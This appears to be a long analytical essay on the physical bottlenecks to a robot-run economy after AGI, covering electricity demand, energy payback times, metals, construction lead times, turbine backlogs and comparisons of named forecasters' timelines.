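In Binder's model of the transition, American electricity takes about four years to double, longer than machinery, metals or construction. The model is too coarse to include the turbines, transformers and power lines that could delay the expansion.

### The electricity a billion robots would use

The world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. Averaged over the year, that is 3,700 gigawatts (GW). WAM's *Global electricity generation more than doubled from 2000 to 2025* (2026) gives a slightly lower US government figure of 31,800 TWh. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports an increase of more than 850 TWh during 2025, or 97 GW on average.

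Binder assumes that a working robot draws about 1 kilowatt. A billion robots working around the clock would then draw 1,000 GW and use 8,760 TWh a year, or 27 percent of the electricity generated in 2025. Power companies would take just over ten years to add that much generation at 2025's pace. The robots' share of consumption would be higher, because some electricity never reaches customers. They would need 31 percent of the 28,600 TWh consumed in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026).

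Electricity supply is growing faster than it used to. If governments carry out the policies they have announced, the IEA expects generation to reach 43,964 TWh by 2035. The increase would be enough to power a billion robots if nothing else used it, but the IEA assumes that electric cars, air conditioners and data centers will.

Robot numbers could also grow much faster than the power supply. The next table uses the earlier scenario, in which factories make 7.5 million humanoids in 2030, production doubles every year, and each robot lasts five years.

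| Year | Robots added to the working fleet | Extra electricity they use per year | Compared with the world's increase in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 30 million | 260 TWh | 0.3 times |
| 2034 | 120 million | 1,050 TWh | 1.2 times |
| 2036 | 465 million | 4,070 TWh | 4.8 times |
| 2037 | 930 million | 8,150 TWh | 9.6 times |

Until about 2033, the robots' own electricity use would add modestly to normal growth. In about 2037, they would need almost ten times the 2025 increase in electricity in a single year.

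Controlling the robots also takes power. By Binder's central estimate, a 12-kilowatt server can replace 130 workers, so it could control about 32 robots that each do the work of four people. A billion of these robots would need another 370 GW for computing. If the work took ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, the servers alone would use as much electricity as the whole world does now.

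These figures leave out the industry the robots would run. Making one tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours, enough to power a robot continuously for 20 months. An economy that doubled its physical output using present methods would need roughly twice today's electricity, even if the robots used none.

China's electricity generation rose from 1,400 TWh in 2000 to 10,700 TWh in 2025, according to WAM, doubling about every eight and a half years. That is half the speed of Binder's first doubling, even though China had plenty of workers and a government eager to build.

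Much of the new supply will be solar. Builders installed more than 600 GW of solar panels in 2025, by the IEA's count, but a panel reaches its rated output only in strong sunlight. Solar generation rose by about 600 TWh that year, an average of 68 GW, so a billion robots would need nearly 15 years' worth of panels at the 2025 rate. *Electricity is becoming dominant energy source, says IEA chief* (2026) reports that the IEA's head, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the past ten. For the same reason, average output will rise by far less.

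### Energy payback time

An energy system's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If making a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) and the panel produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Suppose all its output went into making more panels. Each panel could then produce one more every ten days, so the number of panels could grow by at most a tenth per day. In general,

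*g* ≤ 1/*P*

where *g* is the growth rate and *P* is the payback time. The limit holds even if labour, land and factories cost nothing, because an economy that needs energy cannot keep growing faster than its energy supply.

The fourth part of Binder's series calculates payback times from the US input-output tables. The calculation includes energy used indirectly, for example to make the machines that make the panels. Binder assumes that robots do all the work, plants run at emergency utilization, and nobody builds anything that only human workers need.

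| | Present mix of fuels | Everything electric, with ordinary solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time of electricity generation | 0.08 years | 1.6 years |
| Limit this sets on growth | 12.3 a year | 0.64 a year |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time at that rate | 7 months | 17 months |

A gas-fired power station quickly makes up for what went into building it because its energy comes from fuel and the station is fairly cheap to build. A solar farm needs no fuel, but all its equipment has to be made before it produces anything. The whole economy grows more slowly than the electricity limit of 0.64 because it also has to build steelworks, machine tools and everything else.

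Both growth rates are optimistic because they leave out construction delays. Including those delays lowers the fossil-fuel figure from 1.15 to 0.88, which Binder calculated earlier in the series. The solar figure also appears to leave out storage, and Binder notes elsewhere that batteries slow growth substantially. Without batteries, factories would stand idle at night, when a robot-run economy would otherwise keep them running.

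Energy limits growth the most in these tables, but only by a moderate margin. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate with present methods would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5, and steel and machine tools would then be the main limits.

### Oil, copper and aluminium

Fossil fuels could power the first doubling or two of the economy. People have extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and about 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second copy of the world's capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including what everyone burned in the meantime. Growing the economy to five times its present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal would last longer still, but burning that much of either would do enormous damage to the climate. An industrial boom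 lasting more than a few years would therefore have to switch to other energy sources, and switching to today's solar panels would slow it down.

Metals are less of a problem. Copper is the most worrying because miners have used up much of the best ore. The average grade has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent now. Halving the grade doubles the rock that a mine must process per tonne of copper and roughly doubles the equipment it needs. By Binder's estimates, an economy twice as large would mine ore with about 0.37 percent copper and need a third more equipment per tonne. An economy ten times as large would mine ore with 0.15 percent copper and need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne as today. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

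Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so the electricity needed for smelting is what limits its supply. Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would reduce the maximum growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

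Robots depend on one scarcer metal, dysprosium, which keeps the strongest magnets in their motors working at high temperatures. Miners have to dig up 50 to 100 times as much of other rare earths to get it. Motors can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but they are about a tenth as strong by the usual measure, so the motors would be heavier.

### A solar film that lasts one year

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. If an economy doubled every few months, a panel built to last only one year would be better value. Binder therefore used the AI model Claude to help design the lightest solar power system that might work for a year.

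The panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fix it with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

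Making a square metre of this film would take about 4.1 MJ. In a sunny place, it would receive an average of 200 watts over day and night, convert a quarter of that, and lose a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring. That leaves 40 watts, so the payback time of the film alone is

4,100,000 joules / 40 watts ≈ 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

With iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into cables, converters and pylons. Binder then adds the energy and time needed to build the smelters and factories, which gives a doubling time of about 16 days. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the doubling time would be about a month, not counting any delays.

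At 40 watts per square metre, a billion robots would need 25,000 square kilometres of perovskite solar film, about the area of Sicily. Materials would run short only at a much larger scale. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the film contains, are enough to generate about 100,000 GW, or 27 times the world's present electricity output.

This is good evidence that physics allows energy supplies to grow very fast, but much weaker evidence about what anyone could build soon after AGI, because Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. Manufacturers do not yet make these two-layer perovskite cells on a large scale. Engineers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, and it would have to last 8,760 hours. Claude also estimated how long each factory would take to build, and most of its estimates were two to three weeks, which is faster than any aluminium smelter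 has ever opened.

The calculation covers only energy. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains. Until engineers develop something like the film, the 17-month doubling time for ordinary solar panels is the more useful figure.

### How long things take to build

Published lead times usually combine the time needed to get permission, wait for equipment, build, and test until everything works properly. The examples below separate the physical work from the rest as far as possible.

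| Project | Construction or manufacture | Other time |
|---|---|---|
| Car factory (Tesla, Shanghai) | 5.5 months | 2.5 months until trial production |
| Chip plant (TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan) | about 22 months | 10 months until mass production |
| Large transformer | 3 months | up to 4 years from order to delivery |
| Large gas turbine | less than 2 years | 5 to 6 years from order to delivery |
| Long power line | about 3 years (Xinjiang to Anhui, China) | about 17 years for permits (SunZia, United States) |
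| Large mine | 2 to 3 years | about 14 years of exploration, studies and planning |
| Nuclear reactor | 4 years (Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan) to 10 years (Vogtle 3, United States) | 4 years for Vogtle's licence |

Permits and planning take most of the time for power lines and mines. The IEA's *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link* says that grid projects often take 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete, compared with one to five for renewable energy projects. China's line to Anhui is more than 3,000 kilometres long, so the physical work doesn't require 15 years. A government could waive most of the paperwork to save time, but it would still have to deal with landowners and protesters. Some of the planning is also useful, because a company that skipped test drilling might build a mine in the wrong place.

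Start-up times depend more on physics. The lining of a new furnace cracks if it heats up too quickly, so operators spend a week or two warming it. A chip plant needs months of test runs before most of its chips work. More robots would not shorten these waits much.

Building also means carrying out a very large number of projects at once. The world will need at least 25 million kilometres of new power lines within a decade, according to the IEA outlook described in UA.News' *Cooling demand surpasses heating demand for first time*. That forecast doesn't include a robot boom. About 8 million people now build, maintain and operate grids, and Industrial News' *Increasing infrastructure needs impacting transmission grid development* reports that the industry needs at least 1.5 million more by 2030.

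Earlier investment decisions also slow any change of direction. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) estimates that such decisions had already fixed about three-quarters of 2026 energy investment when war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies that year.

### Whether a backlog is a limit or only a queue

Gas turbines have the longest purely demand-driven queue in the table. American customers now wait six years on average, according to cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*. The wait was about two years in 2021, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*, so making a turbine can't take longer than that.

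Binder leaves such waits out of the growth calculations, arguing that a backlog measures only the length of the queue. But in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Mitsubishi Power's Javier Cavada attributes the delays to the physical capacity of supply chains, and no longer to a lack of money or demand. A Siemens Energy executive likewise told S&P Global that the market was "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained".

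The length of a queue is easy to estimate:

waiting time = orders outstanding / yearly output

GE Vernova, the largest maker, had 116 GW of turbines under contract in mid-2026 (Jaffe, 2026) and produces about 20 GW a year (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). At that rate, the queue would take 5.8 years to clear, which accounts for essentially the whole wait. More than half of the 116 GW is reservations that customers have not yet turned into firm orders. The 53 GW of firm orders alone would take 2.7 years.

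This supports Binder on the narrow point. If GE Vernova doubled its output tomorrow, the wait would halve, even if each turbine took just as long to make. But a queue also shows that output has not kept up with demand, and the important question for a robot-run economy is how fast output can grow.

Capacity to make gas turbines is growing slowly so far. Worldwide orders exceed 100 GW a year, but factories can make only 60 to 70 GW. Analysts cited by cash.ch expect capacity to reach 87 GW in 2028 and 111 GW in 2030, which is growth of about 14 percent a year from the middle of the present range. Wartime production of planes and tanks grew several times faster. Transformer capacity is also growing slowly. The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* found that waits for transformers and cables had almost doubled in four years, yet Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens’ gas turbine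 backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by only 50 percent by 2030.

Part of the reason is that turbine blades have to survive gas hotter than their own melting point, and the Oak Ridge workshop described by The Vanguard USA found shortages of workers in precision casting and coatings. Newly installed factory machines also take six to 12 months to reach their planned output, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, says in MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026).

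Caution probably matters too. In the decade before the pandemic, customers ordered only about 30 GW a year. If a company built enough factories for today's demand and the data center boom ended, most of them could sit idle. GE Vernova is therefore adding about 400 machines to its existing factories, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive gas demand — and help a turbine-maker*. Strazik said that about 80 percent of the equipment for reaching 30 GW a year would be in place by the end of 2027. If that equipment takes a year to get fully running, output might be close to 30 GW a year by the end of 2028, but the company's target for that year is 24 GW. Shortages elsewhere in the supply chain or a reluctance to expand too soon could explain the difference, but the published figures don't show which.

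Expanding a transformer factory looks easier. Industrial Info Resources describes a $150 million extension to a North Carolina plant that would double the plant's output to 420 medium transformers a year and could start production in 2028. That is a small sum compared with what data centers cost, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Buyers have also found ways around the queue. Some data center developers install more than 100 small turbines on one site, while others buy used machines or turbines based on aircraft engines. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market, as Sonal Patel reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). Customers can also get electricity without burning gas. The world added about 110 GW of batteries in 2025, more than the record for gas-fired capacity added in a single year, according to the IEA's *Global energy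 demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

A backlog is therefore a poor guide to how fast an economy could grow once every industry was expanding together, and Binder is right to leave it out of that calculation. But it matters a great deal for the first doubling, because the first builders would have to wait behind existing customers or outbid them. Outbidding them would get the builders turbines sooner but would not increase the number of turbines available.

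### Why delays matter more in a fast economy

Even without queues, construction time limits growth. In the imaginary economy of steel and machines, growth with a construction lag of *T* years followed the formula

*g* = *r* × *e*^(−*gT*)

where *r* is the growth rate without any lag. The formula can also show what would happen if machines became far more productive while construction stayed slow. Here are the doubling times:

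| Growth rate without a lag | No lag | 3-month lag | 1-year lag | 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 8.3 months | 10.2 months | 14.7 months | 19.5 months |
| 10 a year | 25 days | 2.2 months | 4.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 100 a year | 2.5 days | 4 weeks | 2.5 months | 4.2 months |

Machines that are 100 times as productive make the economy double 100 times as fast if there is no lag, but only about six times as fast if there is a one-year lag. In the bottom row, shortening the lag from one year to three months speeds up growth more than another tenfold rise in productivity would.

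A fast-growing economy has most of its wealth tied up in unfinished projects. With a one-year construction lag and a growth rate of 100 before delays, the economy would become about 30 times larger every year. The plants in use would be those started a year earlier, when the economy was a thirtieth of its present size, so about 97 percent of all the plant paid for would still be under construction.

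*T* is again an average across all the materials in a project, so a factory that takes a year to build has a lag of about six months. Paying for a turbine years in advance creates a financial lag, but the steel for it is still free for other uses.

### Roads, ports and ships

The robots themselves would add little to world freight. A billion of them would weigh 80 million tonnes, less than the cars factories now make in a year. Ships carry 12 to 13 billion tonnes of cargo a year, so even shipping every robot across an ocean would add less than one percent to a single year's cargo.

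Ore, steel and cement for new factories and power stations would weigh far more. However, about 40 percent of sea cargo is coal, oil and gas. If solar power replaced those fuels, the world could double its other sea cargo with only about 20 percent more shipping. The saving would come late, because ships would keep carrying fuel until the solar farms were ready. Tankers also can't carry steel, so shipyards would have to build or convert many vessels. A large hull takes about a year to build.

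Trucks have more spare capacity. American law limits a driver to 11 hours at the wheel in a shift, so a self-driving truck could cover nearly twice the distance in a day. Some mines already use self-driving haul trucks. Most roads are also fairly empty at night. Loading docks would probably fill up before the roads did, and a new mine or solar farm in a desert would need its own road.

Freight takes little energy compared with making the goods. Moving a kilogram of steel 1,000 kilometres by electric train uses about 0.2 MJ, and making it uses about 13. In a fast-growing economy, the time in transit costs more than the energy. If a shipment takes *d* days and the economy doubles every *D* days, then by the time the goods arrive the economy has grown by a factor of

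2^(*d*/*D*)

Iron ore takes about six weeks to travel from Brazil to China. In an economy that doubled every year, demand would grow during the voyage, so miners would have to send 8 percent more ore than if it arrived instantly. If the economy doubled every month, they would have to send 2.6 times as much.

Materials usually make several such journeys. In Binder's solar design, they pass through two or three transport steps between the mine and the finished solar farm, so a ten-day delay at each step adds 20 to 30 days. Each delay includes loading, storage and waiting for a truck as well as the journey itself. Binder expects that AGI could cut most of these delays to less than a day by putting factories next to one another. Aircraft could also save time, but they use about 160 times as much energy per tonne as a large container ship.

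Today's factories are far apart. Australian ore goes to Chinese steelworks, and machines from the Netherlands make chips in Taiwan. These distances are only a small handicap for an economy that doubles once a year, and moving the factories closer together would take longer than the voyages it saved.

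## Whether a sudden arrival of AGI would shorten the build-out

If AGI arrived suddenly in the next few years, the world would probably finish building a robot-run economy sooner. But the delay between AGI's arrival and that finish would be longer, because fewer robots, chip plants and power stations would be ready for AGI to use.

### Early and late AGI

Suppose factories make 200,000 humanoids a year at the start of 2028, the level Denain and Rivière assume. Suppose also that production doubles every two years before AGI and every year after it. The build-out ends when factories make 200 million robots a year, enough to maintain a fleet of a billion if each robot lasts five years.

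| Scenario | AGI arrives | Robots made per year by then | Build-out ends | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | 2028 | 200,000 | 2038 | 10 years |
| Late AGI, robot production grows beforehand | 2036 | 3.2 million | 2042 | 6 years |
| Late AGI, robot production does not grow beforehand | 2036 | 200,000 | 2046 | 10 years |

Getting AGI eight years earlier brings the end date forward by only four years, because the build-out starts from an industry that has had eight fewer years of ordinary growth. In the bottom row, weaker AI never makes robots useful, so nobody has a reason to build more of them before AGI arrives. A sudden arrival therefore slows the build-out in itself, and helps only if it also means that AGI comes earlier.

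If production doubles every *D*₀ years before AGI and every *D*₁ years after it, each year by which AGI comes sooner brings the end date forward by

1 − *D*₁/*D*₀

years, or half a year in this example. The two-year doubling time before AGI is a guess. Humanoid production is now doubling much faster than that, but from a tiny base and mostly for entertainment and research. The faster robot production grows without AGI, the less the date of AGI matters to it.

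80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a late arrival of this kind, in which AI progress slows after 2028 as computing power becomes harder to expand, and the last obstacles to autonomous AI fall sometime in the 2030s. Society would have longer to prepare and might have more robots in place, but there might also be more conflict. Binder estimates that electricity would take about four years to double starting from present conditions, so it could double faster after a late arrival.

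Growth could also accelerate sharply without sudden AGI. By 80,000 Hours' account, Epoch AI's *GATE* model starts when AI can do 10 percent of economically important tasks. On its default assumptions, world output doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after 15. The model leaves out the robots that manual work requires, so it probably greatly overstates how fast output would grow in factories and mines.

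### Which parts of a project more thinking would shorten

An AGI would at first add a great deal of thinking and very little physical capacity. How much that shortens the delay depends on what the builders are waiting for. Here is an illustrative factory that takes 40 months from the first sketch to full output:

| Stage | Months now | Months that are mostly thinking | What remains slow |
|---|---|---|---|
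| Design | 6 | 5 | testing prototypes |
| Permits | 8 | 2 | hearings, notice periods and appeals |
| Construction | 14 | 3 | laying foundations and installing machines |
| Commissioning | 4 | 2 | test runs |
| Learning to reach full output | 8 | 4 | making products and seeing what fails |
| Total | 40 | 16 | |

The split between thinking and everything else is a guess, but the 18 months of construction and commissioning are realistic. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* says most factories take one to two years from groundbreaking to operation.

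If a share *p* of the time can go *k* times as fast, the total falls to this fraction of what it was:

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors will speed up a program. Here *p* is 16/40, or 0.4. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the total to 0.64 of 40 months, or just under 26 months. Thinking a thousand times as fast cuts it to just over 24 months, saving less than two more months.

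Governments and builders could save just as much time without AGI. Suppose a government cut the wait for permits from six months to one, and crews working day and night cut physical construction from 11 months to four. If thinking were also ten times as fast, the factory would be finished in under 14 months.

A build-out consists mostly of copies of existing factories, so faster thinking would save less time. A second factory of the same type needs hardly any design, which leaves 34 months of work. About 11 of those are thinking, so even instant thought would leave 23. But the formula treats the physical work as fixed, and an AGI might reduce it by designing a factory assembled from ready-made modules, or a robot joint that needs no precision gearbox. Such changes could save more time than faster paperwork.

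The formula also applies to research. The world has about 10 million scientists, and 80,000 Hours suggests AI could multiply their effective number a hundredfold. It cites a Forethought estimate that a century of technological progress could then take less than ten years. If the century's experiments still had to happen one after another at today's speed, this would be possible only if thinking made up at least 90 percent of research time. Mathematics might meet that condition, but robotics would not, because someone has to run a new joint until it wears out. Laboratories can speed up testing by running a thousand joints at once and under heavier loads than normal, but this takes equipment. Forethought says some technologies might not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because research on them needs more physical infrastructure.

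### People directed by AI

Forethought expects physical growth to start later than the growth of AI and to be slower at first. AI can learn office work from existing documents, but data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. Algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same.

Forethought then divides the industrial explosion into three stages:

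- AI directs human workers.
- Robots run factories without people.
- Very small machines build things, which Forethought calls nanotechnology.

If AGI arrived suddenly, the stage in which AI directs people would matter most, because it needs almost no new hardware. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would correct their mistakes, improve how whole factories work and coordinate large projects. Forethought gets its estimate of a tenfold gain in output by multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 and rounding down from 12, but all three numbers look high.

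The first doubling comes from better individual work. In the studies Forethought uses, the best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. AI could teach the best workers' methods to others through an earpiece, but it couldn't pass on their strength or practised manual skill, and nobody on an assembly line can work faster than the line. Forethought chooses 2, the top of the range, partly because AI might find better methods than any worker uses now.

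The threefold gain comes from better organisation, since top companies are about three times as productive as the average. But Binder's figure for leading American plants is only about 50 percent above the average. The gains from better organisation and better work also overlap, because part of what makes a company well run is that its workers do their jobs well.

The last doubling would come from office workers moving into manual jobs. About 2.3 billion people now do work that software alone could hardly automate. If the other 1.3 billion workers all joined them, the manual workforce would grow by 57 percent. The increase could be larger in rich countries, which have more office staff. But the new manual workers would need more tools and machines, or would at least have to use the existing ones at night.

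More cautious numbers give 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.6, or a 3.6-fold increase, which is still nearly two doublings of output before robots take over. Even this is too high for steelworks and power stations, which depend far more on equipment than on the number of workers. Construction and repair could gain more, which would help because the build-out needs a lot of construction early on. An AGI that arrived suddenly could therefore make good use of people while it waited for robots, if they were willing to take its instructions.

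### Small machines that copy themselves

Forethought's nanotechnology stage could make the shortage of robots and factories irrelevant. Forethought argues that small things are faster to build, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume, which lets them take in material faster. Some bacteria double in number within hours, fruit flies within days and rats in about six weeks. Animals with brains can multiply far faster than any factory, and Forethought concludes that machines might eventually double in number within days or weeks.

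It also tries to show that robots could become this fast before the Earth was full of them. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, about a billion times the number of humanoids that existed when Forethought wrote. If the doubling time fell tenfold for every thousandfold increase in numbers, it would shrink from a year to about nine hours. The most optimistic learning rate gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is a good reason not to trust extrapolating across a billionfold increase. Forethought also warns that slower progress in other equipment could hold the robots back.

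Fruit flies don't make turbines, either. Companies have grown bacteria in tanks for decades to produce insulin and enzymes, but nobody has used bacteria to make a gearbox. The machines would have to build other machines, directly or through several generations, until they could make everything a modern economy needs.

In her debate with Lee, Cotra suggested that this route might even come first. She thought a superintelligent AI in a data center could direct people and robots in laboratory work and eventually produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought a sufficiently smart AI would probably figure something out, but might need an entirely different kind of technology that took decades to develop. He pointed out that engineers can build aircraft but are nowhere near building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

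The disagreement is over how fast a very intelligent system could do experimental science, and existing robots and factories provide little evidence on that. If Cotra is right, a sudden AGI could skip much of the delay shown in the table of early and late AGI; otherwise, it would still have to build robots and power stations in the usual way.

### Why builders would hurry

The potential profits are very large. 80,000 Hours cites a standard growth model in which the economy grows by 30 percent a year if general-purpose robots cost less than $10,000. Military rivalry could be an even stronger incentive. Binder calculates that if economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

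In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether growing to twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. A rich economy normally takes about 30 years to double. But a country can also double its output by making twice as many of the same tanks, without gaining any new technology. They also ask whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race. A government that can clear land quickly and hold down consumption might well have a shorter delay than the country that built AGI.

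### Slow adoption, weak demand and refusal

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that powerful AI would have sudden effects, and argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Binder expects the boom to draw more people into factories, so the two hardly disagree about the first year or two. They differ much more about the following decade.

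In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. AI companies sell little that regulators watch closely, are already automating their own research, and could take over the work of slow suppliers. This argument is convincing for chip design and running data centers, but less so for power lines and mines, where much of the wait is for permits that AI companies can't issue themselves.

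Binder replies to the same worry by arguing that a few years of slow adoption would be "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for predicting the date of the build-out, but not for predicting how long it will take once AGI arrives. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity to take only about four years, so a few years of slow adoption could nearly double the delay.

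Companies may also hesitate to build if they doubt that anyone will buy the products. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* asks whether consumers could afford them. The reader accepts that an arms race or a ruler's demand for giant statues could use up any amount of production, but doubts that ordinary economies develop this way.

80,000 Hours argues that wages would at first rise for work that AI couldn't yet do, including many manual jobs. It also says that more than half of Americans are worth over $100,000 and would quickly become multimillionaires, and that the government would keep redistributing tax revenue. These points are about the United States, and a farm labourer in a poor country may have no savings or welfare payments. However, consumers would matter less during the build-out than afterwards, because companies would mostly sell machines and materials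 to each other. Investors would only need to believe that there will be customers when the build-out is finished.

Governments could also block the build-out. Binder thinks a lasting refusal is unlikely, because an automated economy could grow up almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, the build-out would move to another. A ban across the United States would let China gain a much larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country from building an automated economy.

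*AI 2040*, a scenario co-written by Kokotajlo and published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes such an agreement. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Its authors recommend this course but do not predict that governments will take it.

People could keep building robots and power stations during a pause on AI. In the example with early and late AGI, postponing AGI by ten years would postpone the end of the build-out by only five, provided robot production kept doubling every two years. The time from AGI to the end of the build-out would then be five years shorter. If governments also restricted robots, less industry would be ready when AGI arrived, and the build-out would end later.

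### What the forecasts measure

Published forecasts seem to differ by decades, but several of them are about different events. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports the views of Kokotajlo and of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, alongside which the earlier forecasts look like this:

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
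| Kokotajlo | an intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | the same | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |
| Cotra | self-sufficient AI | possible by about 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 |
| Lee | self-sufficient AI | under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never |
| Binder | time for electricity to double after full automation becomes possible | about 4 years, with no date for AGI |

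Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about software. If AI improves AI research, and the resulting AI improves it further, progress might speed up enormously without more chips. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give this more than a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. Such a speed-up would produce AGI about as suddenly as possible, and with the fewest robots in place.

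Adding Binder's four years to Erdil's 2040 would put the doubling of electricity in 2044. That only makes sense if Erdil means the year machines become able to do all work. If Erdil means the year they actually do it, many of the new factories and power stations would already exist by 2040.

Cotra and Lee forecast the same event, so they do disagree, but their disagreement seems to be mostly about how long it would take after AGI arrives. In their debate, Cotra recalled Lee writing that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. If AGI did arrive in ten years, Lee's median forecast of 50 years would imply a delay of about 40. He allows 10 to 20 years for turning a working prototype into a huge robot fleet, so most of the remaining time must be for developing a prototype with a human's abilities.

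Faster research could shorten that part. Suppose the prototype would normally take 25 years and manufacturing another 15. If thinking took up 60 percent of the research time and AGI did it ten times as fast, the prototype would take 11.5 years, and the total would fall from 50 years to about 36. That is still much longer than Cotra's ten years, and Lee may already have counted on some of this help.

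Cotra's forecast implies a much shorter delay. In Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that in about five years human involvement would only slow AI research down. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from very little data. That would leave about five years before 2036 to put them to work and build enough actuators. Her forecast assumes that companies automate physical work alongside software, and that poor control limits today's robots more than poor bodies do.

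Binder's model fits Cotra's timetable, because self-sufficient AI needs a far smaller economy than the one Binder expects to double in about four years. But the model starts with machines that can already do every job, and Lee thinks a suitable robot body could take decades to develop.

Several forecasters have since moved towards earlier dates:

- In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, although the plausible range ran from 5 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts "much too conservative".
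- Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, slightly shortened their forecast for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers.
- Erdil once expected the full automation of remote work alone to take about 30 years, in an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview. The 2040 median is only 14 years away and covers full automation.

All these changes respond mainly to progress in software, so they give good reason to expect AGI sooner but only weak reason to expect a shorter build-out afterward. The build-out might even take longer, because industry would have had less time to grow before AGI arrived.

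Evidence about the delay has to come from robots. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have more than tripled in 2026, but he also wants to see robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If that happens, it would support Cotra's view of what limits robots now, but it wouldn't settle Lee's main doubt, which is how long the robots would last.
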